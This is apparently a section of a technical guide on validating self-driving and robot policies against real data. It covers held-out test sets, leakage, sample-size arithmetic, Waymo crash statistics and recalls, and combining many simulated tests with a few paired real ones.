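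Scardecchia and Yang checked whether world models use the actions they are given. They generated each clip a second time with the actions from a different clip, and measured how much further the result was from the recording. In familiar surroundings the pixel error rose by 62% to 102%, so the models did use the actions. On robot setups that the models hadn't trained on, it rose by only 20% to 26%. Part of the difference arises because the substitute actions there came from the same task and were probably similar to the right ones. The models' errors there were also much larger even with the right actions, which left less room for wrong actions to increase them. A tester who plans to use a world model in a new setting should run this check there, with actions from policies that are known to differ. If the wrong actions barely change the video, a difference between two policies' scores in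 that setting has little to do with how they act.

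## Holding out enough real data

A score from any generated test means little until someone compares it with real results. That comparison can go wrong if the real recordings have already influenced the system under test, or if there are too few of them to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

### What "held out" has to mean

A held-out real test set must contain only recordings or runs that the policy, the generator, the labelling model and the judge have never trained on, and that nobody has used to tune any of them or to choose between versions. In most of machine learning, data counts as held out if the model under test did not train on it. That rule is too weak for a pipeline with a generator, because information from a recording can also reach the policy through other models and people.

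When real data is held out for testing, the generator's training set is the easiest place to overlook. Suppose a company trains a world model on its entire fleet archive and later sets aside 500 of those drives to test a policy. The policy's training log will correctly contain no record of those drives. But the world model trained on them, so the scenes it generates may contain the same junctions and parked vans, or the same wheelchair user on the same crossing. A policy that trains on these scenes can score higher on the real test without driving any better elsewhere.

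The leak also makes the generated test look more trustworthy than it is, because it raises the real-test score and narrows the gap between the two. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of generated runs and would succeed in 70% of real runs on unfamiliar streets. If leakage raises its score on the 500 real drives to 85%, the company will conclude that the generated test overstates the success rate by 5 points, when it actually overstates it by 20.

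The experiments with face photographs suggest that a generator trained on a large archive probably doesn't copy most of it. Rare clips are more likely to be copied because engineers often give them extra weight in training, and they are also the clips a tester most wants to hold out.

The company can prevent this by reserving the test drives before anyone trains the generator and having every training job check its inputs against the list of reserved drives. If the generator has already trained on the whole archive, removing drives from the policy's training set won't help, so the company needs new recordings. Public datasets carry a further risk because a general vision-language model used as labeller or judge may have trained on them too.

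People also leak information from the test set, but more slowly. An engineer who adjusts the judge's instructions until its verdicts on the test runs look right has fitted the judge to those runs. Comparing 30 versions of a policy on the test set and shipping the best also fits the policy to that set, if only slightly.

### Splitting by drive, time, place and vehicle

A car's camera may record ten frames a second, so a random split of the frames will leave almost every test frame with a near-copy in the training set. All frames from one drive therefore have to go in the same set, along with any recordings of the same event by other cars in the fleet.

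A split by time puts drives up to a certain date in the training set and later drives in the test set. This resembles actual use, since software always drives after its training data end. It also brings new roadworks and weather into the test, though the streets may be the same. A split by vehicle shows whether the system depends on how one car's cameras are mounted, but two robotaxis in one city also drive the same streets. Only a split by place tests the system on roads that are new to it.

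Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how much scores in online mapping depend on testing in the same places used for training. In online mapping, a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors, without a stored map. The public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 separated training and test data by time, but their cars had driven the same streets repeatedly. Lilja and colleagues made new splits with separate areas for training and testing, then retrained the models. The scores below are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, for the model MapTRv2.

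| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, repaired split | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Score on the original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score on the repaired split | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Score when training and test come from different cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, the score fell by almost two thirds. The models had partly learned to recognise locations and reproduce their maps from training. One model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that wasn't visible in any camera image. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split and by at most 0.7 on the repaired one.

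The methods mostly kept their ranking, so a developer choosing between them on the original split would usually have chosen correctly. But some conclusions about design changed. For example, training the model to estimate depth as well raised the score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split but brought no significant gain on the repaired one.

Other tasks are probably affected less. A model can memorise a street's layout because it stays the same, whereas the pedestrians change from one drive to the next. nuScenes also covers only about five square kilometres. But a policy has to handle both the layout and the pedestrians, and a generator trained on the original nuScenes training set can pass on the layout of most test locations.

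The right split depends on the claim the developer wants to make. A robotaxi company that will serve only streets it has already driven can reasonably test on those streets at later dates. A company that sells a driver-assistance system for a whole country needs test drives from towns that appear in neither the policy's training data nor the generator's.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a proportion $p$ of the cases in some slice. The probability that it misses none of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 299$, this comes to just under 5%. A tester who sees no misses in 299 cases can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. In general, the number of cases needed is

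$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If the tester allows one miss, the same claim takes 473 cases, and with two misses it takes 628. The tester has to set the number of cases in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a pass by luck.

A test that allows no misses can also fail good systems. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would miss at least one of 299 cases, and so fail, 78% of the time. One with a rate of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time. A team that expects to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a larger test that allows some misses.

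Rare slices take much more work to collect. If wheelchair users at dusk are 2% of the pedestrians a car encounters, a team that records at random needs about 15,000 encounters to expect 299 of them. It would still have a roughly even chance of falling a little short, and would need about 16,400 encounters to be 95% sure of having enough.

These figures assume independent cases, which frames of video are not. If a detector misses a wheelchair user in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. Let $m$ be the number of frames in a group and $\rho$ the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if they always give the same result. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

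$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For groups of ten frames with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the tester needs about 1,645 frames from about 165 encounters, instead of 299 frames. The correction describes the uncertainty of an average and is only approximate for a test without misses. A cautious tester would count each encounter as a single result and collect 299 encounters, however many frames each contains. Encounters can also be related: 30 recordings of the same person on the same daily journey provide far less evidence than recordings of 30 different people.

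Exposing a large shared blind spot takes far fewer real cases than proving that a miss rate is low. The wheelchair detector from the worked example missed 5% of wheelchair users at dusk in generated images and 60% on real streets. In 20 independent real encounters, it would miss 12 on average. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would miss five or more of the 20 only about 0.3% of the time, so five misses are enough to reject the rate measured on generated images. A team with a small budget can learn a lot from a few dozen real encounters in each of many slices before spending heavily on any one slice. Samples this small can't reliably detect a modest difference, such as 5% against 8%, although combining them with generated results can sometimes make the estimates more precise.

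### From encounters to fatal crashes

Deaths are so rare that the same arithmetic leads to enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The American road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles at the time. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need twelve and a half years. One death on the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

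Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016). By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, most of them after it began paid service. The company has almost reached RAND's distance, but it did so by running the commercial operation that the distance was supposed to justify beforehand.

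The evidence from this mileage is strong for injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three crashes when 58 were expected. Chance can noticeably affect a count that small, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

Other researchers have also found large reductions. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study over roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's rate of bodily-injury insurance claims was 92% below that of drivers in general and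 90% below that of drivers in the latest cars.

Paddock warned in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, but this proved too pessimistic for injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles in which the rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark. The difference showed up early because it was large and injuries are common enough to measure over that distance.

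At the national rate that RAND used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in only about three deaths. Even if an autonomous fleet drove that far without a death, this would show little more than that its death rate is probably lower than the human rate. To show that its rate is 80% lower, the fleet would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

Dividing the mileage into subsets also quickly reduces the data available for each one. Waymo lists seven injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93. If wheelchair users were involved in 2% of such crashes, about two would be expected, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 16% chance of recording none. The 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta could easily be luck, because the benchmark for its 8.6 million miles is only about 1.9 crashes. Los Angeles also had no serious crashes against a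 benchmark of about ten, which is hard to explain by chance.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. It adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. It also pools results from every software version the company has used. Between the end of December 2025 and the end of June 2026, the fleet covered about 100 million driverless miles, so a version in service for two months at that pace would drive about 34 million, an eighth of RAND's distance. A developer who counts earlier miles as evidence for a new version has to assume that the update introduced no new dangerous behaviour. Waymo says that these statistics don't establish that a system is "safe enough", which it decides for each release with separate methods.

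### What each way of collecting data reveals

A developer can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles before every release, and most slices don't require that many. The developer can choose among several sources of real data, each with different gaps.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | How the system perceives a rare slice | How common the slice is, and cases unlike those at the chosen sites |
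| Test track | How the car physically responds, over repeated trials | Hazards that nobody thought to stage |
| Silent running in customer cars | Rare situations in many places, and how the policy would have reacted | The consequences of the policy's own actions |
| Supervised road driving | The policy's own driving in real traffic | What would have happened after the safety driver took over |

Targeted collection means sending cars where the condition is common. Near a hospital where wheelchair users make up 20% of pedestrians, a team would find 299 of them among about 1,500 people, a tenth of the number it would need with random sampling. But wheelchair users near hospitals may more often have a companion pushing the chair, so a good result there doesn't show how the system handles someone crossing a main road alone. Recording at several kinds of site reduces this problem.

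On a test track, the tester can measure whether the brakes and tyres stop the car in time, which no recording can show. Tracks suit tests of a few important manoeuvres, such as stopping for water across the road, but they offer little variety because their props are limited and their traffic is coordinated by hand.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new policy receives the sensor data while a person or older software drives, and the car records what the policy would have done. A million customer cars covering 27 miles a day would pass RAND's 275 million miles in about ten days, but these miles don't count towards that distance because the policy drives none of them. If the policy would have braked late, the person brakes instead, and nobody learns whether the late braking would have caused a crash.

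Selective uploading can create another gap. If cars upload only clips with hard braking or a large difference between the driver's actions and the policy's, the data may never include a wheelchair user whom the software doesn't recognise and for whom the driver didn't need to brake. The developer should also upload a random sample of ordinary driving.

Supervised road driving, which regulators may require anyway, is the only one of the four in which the policy drives through ordinary traffic. But the safety driver takes over to prevent the crashes that the tester wants to count. A tester can replay a takeover in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have crashed, but the result then depends partly on the simulator. If that simulator is the generator under examination, its errors affect the real-test score. It is safer to report takeovers as a separate measure and have people judge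 whether each was necessary.

### Labels that don't come from the pipeline

People should label the test set from the raw recordings, because an automatic labeller may share the policy's mistakes. Human labellers can use evidence the policy didn't have at the time, such as later frames in which a person comes closer, or lidar if the policy uses only cameras.

The labels have to have a lower error rate than the one claimed for the detector. If labelers mark a pedestrian who isn't there in 1% of 299 cases, a perfect detector will appear to miss about three pedestrians. It is worse for safety when labelers overlook a real pedestrian, because that can hide a real miss by the detector.

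Two people who label the same data separately can estimate how many items they both missed. Suppose one marks 90 wheelchair users, the other marks 85, and 80 appear on both lists. Together they have found 95. If they overlook people independently, the estimated total is $90 \times 85 / 80$, or about 96, so they have missed about one. The true number is probably higher, because a figure in deep shadow is hard for both people to see, just as some inputs are hard for every team of programmers to handle. This shared difficulty makes the lists overlap more than they would if the misses were independent, which makes the estimate too low.

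### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, give examples of what field data can expose. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted its service that day where such floods were likely, and then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

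The system would probably have passed a perception test on a recording of that road, because it detected the water. The fault was in what the car did next. A tester using held-out recordings can't find such a fault without also examining the planned path, and a closed-loop trial on a track would show it more directly.

The second case concerns freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

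Waymo began updating the software of the 3,871 affected vehicles on 16 June, and freeway service started to resume on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight later incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, writes that Waymo released another update on 6 November, but that three cars entered coned-off freeway lanes a few days later. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that none of these later incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November.

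For a tester, "construction zones" turned out to be several categories. A closure sign on a ramp and a row of cones beside a moving lane look different and call for different decisions, so good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the other. Seven failures on one day, in cars with the same software, are probably closer to one independent observation than to seven. The filings also don't include the number of closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate from them.

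Field data can also show whether a fix worked. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had fixed the problem. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal.

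None of this is evidence of circular validation. The filings on floods and construction zones don't mention simulation or generated data, and they don't describe how Waymo tested the software before release. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the construction-zone recall, also warns against blaming the problem solely on world models. It says that failing to recognise a closure is a perception problem, while ranking it below another hazard is a planning problem, although the car enters the closed area in both cases.

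The crash statistics are consistent with the recalls. The cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets, but they repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. The crash comparison doesn't capture those incidents because the human benchmark excludes freeways, and an incident without a collision doesn't count as a crash on any road. A developer that relied on crash rates alone would have no measure of this problem until somebody was hurt.

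### Reusing and renewing the test set

Each time a team tests another version on the same recordings, it gets another chance to pass by luck. A version with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If a team tries 20 such versions and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The team can correct for this in advance by dividing the permitted 5% risk among the attempts. For 20 attempts, each gets 0.25%, which requires 597 cases without a miss. Allowing 20 attempts therefore requires only about twice as many cases as allowing one. The guarantee holds even if engineers change the system after every failure, as long as they learn only that it failed and stop at the first pass. If they see which recordings the system missed, they can fix those and leave similar cases broken, so the calculation no longer applies.

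Engineers need to see failures to repair them, so a developer should keep two sets of real data. The engineers can study the development set freely. A separate group holds the final set and reports only whether a version passed. If a version fails the final test in some slice, the engineers collect new examples of that slice for development. If a failure is too dangerous to keep from the engineers, the testers should give them the recording and replace it in the final set with a new one.

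After a repair, testers should run the whole final set again. DoNews cites research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who found that safety training can improve a driving model in some situations while making it worse in others. A test limited to construction zones would miss needless braking that the repair caused elsewhere.

A final set needs to be renewed when the team has used up the planned number of attempts, or when the cars get new sensors or enter a new city. Seasonal changes and new styles of roadworks require additional recordings even if nobody has looked at the old ones. Retired recordings are still useful for development or for training the generator, but they can't return to the final set afterward, because any policy later trained on that generator's output may have learned from them.

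## Combining many generated tests with a few real ones

A few dozen real tests give only a rough estimate of how often a system fails, while a large generated test gives a precise estimate that may be wrong by an unknown amount. A tester can combine the two by running a small number of scenarios both in reality and in the generator, measuring the average difference in results, and using it to correct the estimate from a much larger generated test.

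### The corrected estimate

A paired test is one scenario run both in reality and in the generator. Suppose a tester has $n$ pairs, and write $Y_i$ for the real result of pair $i$ and $G_i$ for the generated one. A result can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or a measurement such as the distance to the nearest car. The tester also runs $N$ other scenarios in the generator alone, with results $G'_j$. The corrected estimate of the real-test score is

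$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - G_i).$$

The first term is an ordinary generated-test score. The second is the average real-minus-generated difference, which estimates the inflation with its sign reversed.

For example, suppose a policy passes 92% of 20,000 generated-only scenarios, and 500 pairs turn out as follows.

| | Passed in the generator | Failed in the generator |
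|---|---|---|
| Passed in reality | 400 | 10 |
| Failed in reality | 55 | 35 |

In the pairs, the policy passed 91% of the generated runs and 82% of the real ones, a difference of −9 points, so the corrected estimate is 83%. This is one point higher than the pass rate on the real runs alone because the policy did slightly worse on the generated versions of the paired scenarios than on the other 20,000. The 500 paired scenarios were therefore probably a little harder than average, and the estimate adjusts for that.

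### How much precision the generated tests add

The two terms come from separate scenarios, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-G)}{n}.$$

When $N$ is large, the first part is close to zero, and the precision depends on how much the difference $Y-G$ varies between scenarios. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the ideal simulator for this purpose differs from reality by the same amount in every trial. A generator that always puts the nearest car two metres too far away would be much more useful than one that is right on average but wrong by an unpredictable amount each time, because a few pairs would reveal the constant error exactly.

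Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_G$ be the standard deviations of the real and generated results, and $\rho$ the correlation between them across scenarios. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-G) = \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_G^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_G.$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, this is larger than $\sigma_Y^2$ whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5. The corrected estimate is then less precise than the plain average of the real results. To avoid this, the tester can give the generated results a weight $w$:

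$$\hat\mu_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_i + w\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j G'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_i\right).$$

With $w=1$ this is the original estimate, and with $w=0$ it ignores the generator. The expression in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, so any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2w\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_G + w^2\sigma_G^2\right) + \frac{w^2\sigma_G^2}{N}.$$

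Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight and the smallest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_G}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{w^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With abundant generated tests, the variance is therefore $1-\rho^2$ times that of the real tests alone. The table shows how many unpaired real tests would be as precise as 500 pairs, assuming unlimited generated tests and equal standard deviations.

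| Correlation | With a weight of 1 | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 357 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 667 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 1,389 |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 5,128 |

Statisticians call this method control variates. Prediction-powered inference applies the same kind of correction when many results come from a machine-learning model and a few come from people or experiments.

In the example with 500 pairs, the correlation is 0.49 and the best weight is about 0.64. The estimate becomes 82.6%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the real tests alone. Getting the same margin from real tests alone would take about 650 of them.

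This correlation compares one policy's results across scenarios, while most world-model studies report correlations across policies. When results are pass or fail, inflation limits how high the correlation can be. The policy in the example failed 90 real runs but only 45 generated ones. Even if all 45 had matched real failures, the correlation would have been at most 0.67, and the real tests would have been worth about 890. A policy that trained on the generator's scenes will tend to fail fewer of them, which lowers this limit further. If it passes every generated scenario, the generated results don't vary, so they add no information to the real runs.

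### Why a shared generator need not bias the estimate

The derivation doesn't require the generator to be accurate or independent of the policy's training data, because the generator's errors affect $G'_j$ and $G_i$ alike and so cancel on average. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the unweighted estimate to evaluate robots, states that it is unbiased regardless of the simulator's fidelity. A developer can therefore test a policy in the generator that trained it, provided the pairs are representative of real use, the generated-only scenarios come from the same population, and nobody has used the pairs to train or tune the generator or the policy.

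A tester who pairs only daytime drives measures the inflation only for daytime driving and has no grounds for applying it to a test that includes night driving.

The generated-only scenarios can cause a subtler error. If the generator invents them, they occur in its own proportions $g_k$ instead of the real proportions $p_k$. In the notation used earlier for slices, where $s_k$ is the generated error rate and $R$ the real error rate overall, the unweighted estimate of the error rate then averages

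$$R + \sum_k (g_k - p_k)\,s_k.$$

The pairs remove the error from depicting scenarios wrongly, but not the error from generating them in the wrong proportions. Reweighting can remove that error too, but starting each generated scenario from a randomly chosen real recording is simpler.

Tuning the generator on the pairs can bias the estimate while making it look more precise. Suppose a generator overstates a policy's success rate by 10 points, and engineers adjust it until the real and generated results agree in the 500 pairs. If the generator still overstates success by 8 points everywhere else, the correction will be zero and the estimate will be 8 points too high. The margin of error will also shrink, because the tuning has raised the correlation within the pairs. The real half of each pair therefore needs the same protection as any other held-out real test.

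### Conditions too rare to appear in the pairs

A condition that occurs once in 1,000 scenes has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 randomly chosen scenes ($0.999^{500}$). If it is absent, the correction contains no information about it, however many generated tests the developer adds.

Suppose the condition is a wheelchair user crossing at dusk, and the policy fails 60% of these crossings in reality but only 5% in the generator. These crossings add 0.055 points to the overall inflation. If none appears in the pairs, the correction leaves this amount out. If one appears and the policy fails only the real run, that pair changes the correction by 0.2 points, almost four times the correct amount. These errors average out over many hypothetical samples, so the estimate is unbiased, but the tester has only one sample. In both cases the overall score hardly changes, so an accurate average can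 still hide a dangerous failure.

The calculated margin of error is also unreliable when failures are rare. If the real and generated results agree in all 500 pairs, the usual formula estimates the variance of the difference as zero, even though the two could still disagree in up to 0.6% of scenes, at 95% confidence. That limit is far too high for a system that should fail less than once in 10,000 scenes.

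The tester can instead collect pairs specifically for the dangerous slice, calculate a separate correction for it, and combine the results from all slices in their real-world proportions. The tester should also measure the correlation within that slice, because a generator trained on few examples of wheelchairs may predict results less accurately there than in ordinary cases.

### Savings in driving and robotics

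In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to real driving at NVIDIA. They reconstructed 138 real intersection events from driving logs in a simulator and ran the same policy there. They then added 781 simulated intersection events that had no matching real results. The combined estimate of the distance to the nearest vehicle was as precise as one from 807 real tests.

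Because the correlation was 0.995, the number of simulated scenes was the main limit on precision. Even a perfect simulator could not have made the estimate more precise than real tests of all 919 scenes. The correlation was probably so high because a reconstruction starts with the other vehicles where the recording shows them, and their positions largely determine the distance. A world model that generates the traffic after the first frame would probably produce a lower correlation. Distances are also easier to predict than the rare events, such as collisions, that matter most for safety.

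The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 pairs of real and simulated runs and found a correlation of only 0.07. They then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used up 50 of the pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6% compared with averaging all 200 real runs.

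In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed SureSim, which applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and copied the robot, cameras and table into a physics simulator. They then tested two policies on picking up and placing the objects. Each estimate used 60 real-simulated pairs and several hundred or more additional simulated objects.

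| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real tests |
| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| Badithela and colleagues, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
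| Badithela and colleagues, general policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the test included a fourth, harder starting position. Without it, the correlation disappeared. The simulator apparently predicted that the hard position would cause more failures, but not which objects would cause failures at the easier positions. A correlation measured across mixed conditions can therefore be a poor guide to precision within one subset of those conditions.

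With the best weight and a correlation of 0.72, the large-sample formula gives a saving of about 52%. SureSim saves less, partly because it uses a weight of 1 and partly because its confidence intervals are valid for small samples. Badithela and colleagues warn that Sim2Val's intervals lack this guarantee because they depend on a variance estimated from the pairs. In simulated checks, those intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should, and adding more simulations could make this worse.

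SureSim's guarantee holds only if the additional simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones, but Badithela and colleagues took them from a separate library and removed types that had no real counterpart. They acknowledge that a large library of real objects with matching 3D models would be better, but none exists. If the library contains a larger share of easy objects than the real collection, the estimate will be too high, and the pairs won't correct it.

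NVIDIA says the driving simulator in Sim2Val is AlpaSim, which the company also uses to train policies. With a newer tool, AlpaGym, developers can reward a policy using AlpaSim's own metrics, according to NVIDIA's guide. The correlation of 0.995 may not hold for a policy trained this way, since the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The inflation changes with the policy, so a developer needs new pairs after retraining.

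### Making paired runs in practice

A tester can run the real test first and rebuild it in simulation, as Luo and colleagues did, or set up matching scenes in advance, as Badithela and colleagues did. With a learned world model, the tester can start both runs from the same camera image and instruction, as *PiL-World* (2026) does. The generated run must use the same version of the policy and the same rule for success as the real run.

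Even a perfect simulator can't predict every real result, because the same policy may succeed once and fail the next time from almost the same position. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of the scenes and 50% of the time in the other half. If the tester pairs each real run with one run in a perfect simulator, the correlation between real and simulated results is only 0.19, and 500 real tests are worth about 520 without simulation. If the tester averages many simulated runs of each scene, the correlation rises to 0.44, and the 500 real tests are worth about 620. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point, and used the same random seed in both environments.

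A Swedish project called EVIDENT encountered many of the practical problems while testing a full-sized car. The partners equipped a Volvo XC90 with computers that could record its sensor data and control its brakes, throttle and steering. They drove five use cases on a test track, ran the same cases in simulation, and compared the results. The simulators were conventional, but a tester using a learned generator would need the same kind of track data. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025) collected the participants' accounts through a workshop and a survey, and list 17 difficulties in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*.

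Failed sensors left gaps in the recordings, so fewer test cases had complete results. This makes estimates less precise, and it also biases them if the gaps aren't random. If a sensor fails mostly in rain, for example, the remaining pairs will underrepresent rain. Vinnova's *Enabling Virtual Validation and Verification for ADAS and AD Features*, a summary from the Swedish innovation agency that funded the project, mentions a broken radar, a fully booked track and staff leaving the partner companies. The project had originally planned broader simulations.

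The real and simulated recordings also used different time steps, which made them hard to align. At 50 km/h, a timing error of 0.1 seconds shifts the car by 1.4 metres, enough to make a correct simulation of braking look wrong. Participants suggested synchronising the clocks, marking the start of each scenario in the recording, and rehearsing the process from data collection to analysis before the main tests.

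Many simulated sensors were idealised and never failed to detect an obstacle. Suppliers were reluctant to share accurate models because these could reveal trade secrets. A simulator with perfect sensors can't predict which real runs will fail because of a missed detection, which lowers the correlation between simulated and real results.

The partners had to change scenarios and adjust simulations by hand several times, often with little documentation. Aligning a simulated road with the track before a test is normal preparation, but adjusting the simulation after seeing the real result uses the paired tests to tune it. Without a record, nobody can later tell which adjustments were preparation and which were tuning. The partners also had too few runs per scenario for statistically significant conclusions. Such paired track tests can therefore expose faults in a simulator without providing enough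 data for a reliable correction.

*Empirical Simulation Validation* (Hungar, Temme and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar comparison in Germany that ran the same automated driving software in a simulator and in a research vehicle on a proving ground. In June 2026 the Swedish partners began Vinnova's *EVIDENT 2*, a two-year follow-up to develop ways to correlate virtual and physical tests and measure the credibility of simulations.

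### Using real data without pairs

Developers often have real results that they can't pair, such as those from older policies or other cities. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a network that predicts a test result from a description of the scene. The method averages the network's predictions over many real scenes in which the policy hasn't been tested, then corrects that average with real results that the network hasn't seen. The network can learn from biased simulations or old policies without biasing the estimate, but the untested scenes and the real results used for the correction must come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

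One experiment used AlpaSim runs in place of real driving and combined 200 results from a new driving policy with 1,000 from each of five earlier versions. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, making it about as precise as one from 325 results of the new policy alone. In a second experiment, a policy trained in the United States planned paths for recorded scenes in Germany. Adding the American results and 86,848 untested German scenes reduced the variance by 15% to 20%. The network also helped with a physical robot arm that stacked blocks, using 100 real runs and 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy.

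In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) accept some bias to reduce variance. Before each real trial, their method uses a bank of simulators to predict whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and it gives the trial more weight when the prediction is more confident. When they measured how accurately a real robot arm placed a bucket, most banks gave a better estimate than the plain average, especially towards the end of the 30 trials, but a deliberately skewed bank did not. In a comparison with 30 real samples, SureSim was less accurate than the plain average, though it does provide valid confidence intervals. The practical version of the betting method has no comparable guarantee, which makes it harder to use for a release decision.

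### Estimating real error mostly from synthetic data

Testers most need extra data for small groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) proposed generating it from the real test set. Their method, 3S, trains a generator on that set, produces many artificial cases for a small group, and tests the model on them. On tabular data, they found this more accurate for small groups than using only the group's real cases. The generator can learn patterns from the whole test set and apply them to the group.

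The benefit of adding generated tests depends on the size of the generator's error. Suppose a detector misses 60% of cases in a slice. An estimate from 20 real cases has a standard error of 11 points, so a generated test that is wrong by 5 points would be more accurate. With 500 real cases, the standard error is about 2 points, and the same generated test would be less accurate. If the generated test gave a miss rate of 5%, it would be wrong by 55 points, which is worse than even the estimate from 20 real cases.

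3S avoids one cause of circular validation because its generator learns from test data that the model never trained on. It still assumes that patterns in the rest of the data also hold in the small group. When van Breugel and colleagues use it to predict performance after a change in population, they also assume that the relationships between the changed features and everything else stay the same. They train several generators and estimate uncertainty from the spread of the results, but this misses any error the generators share.

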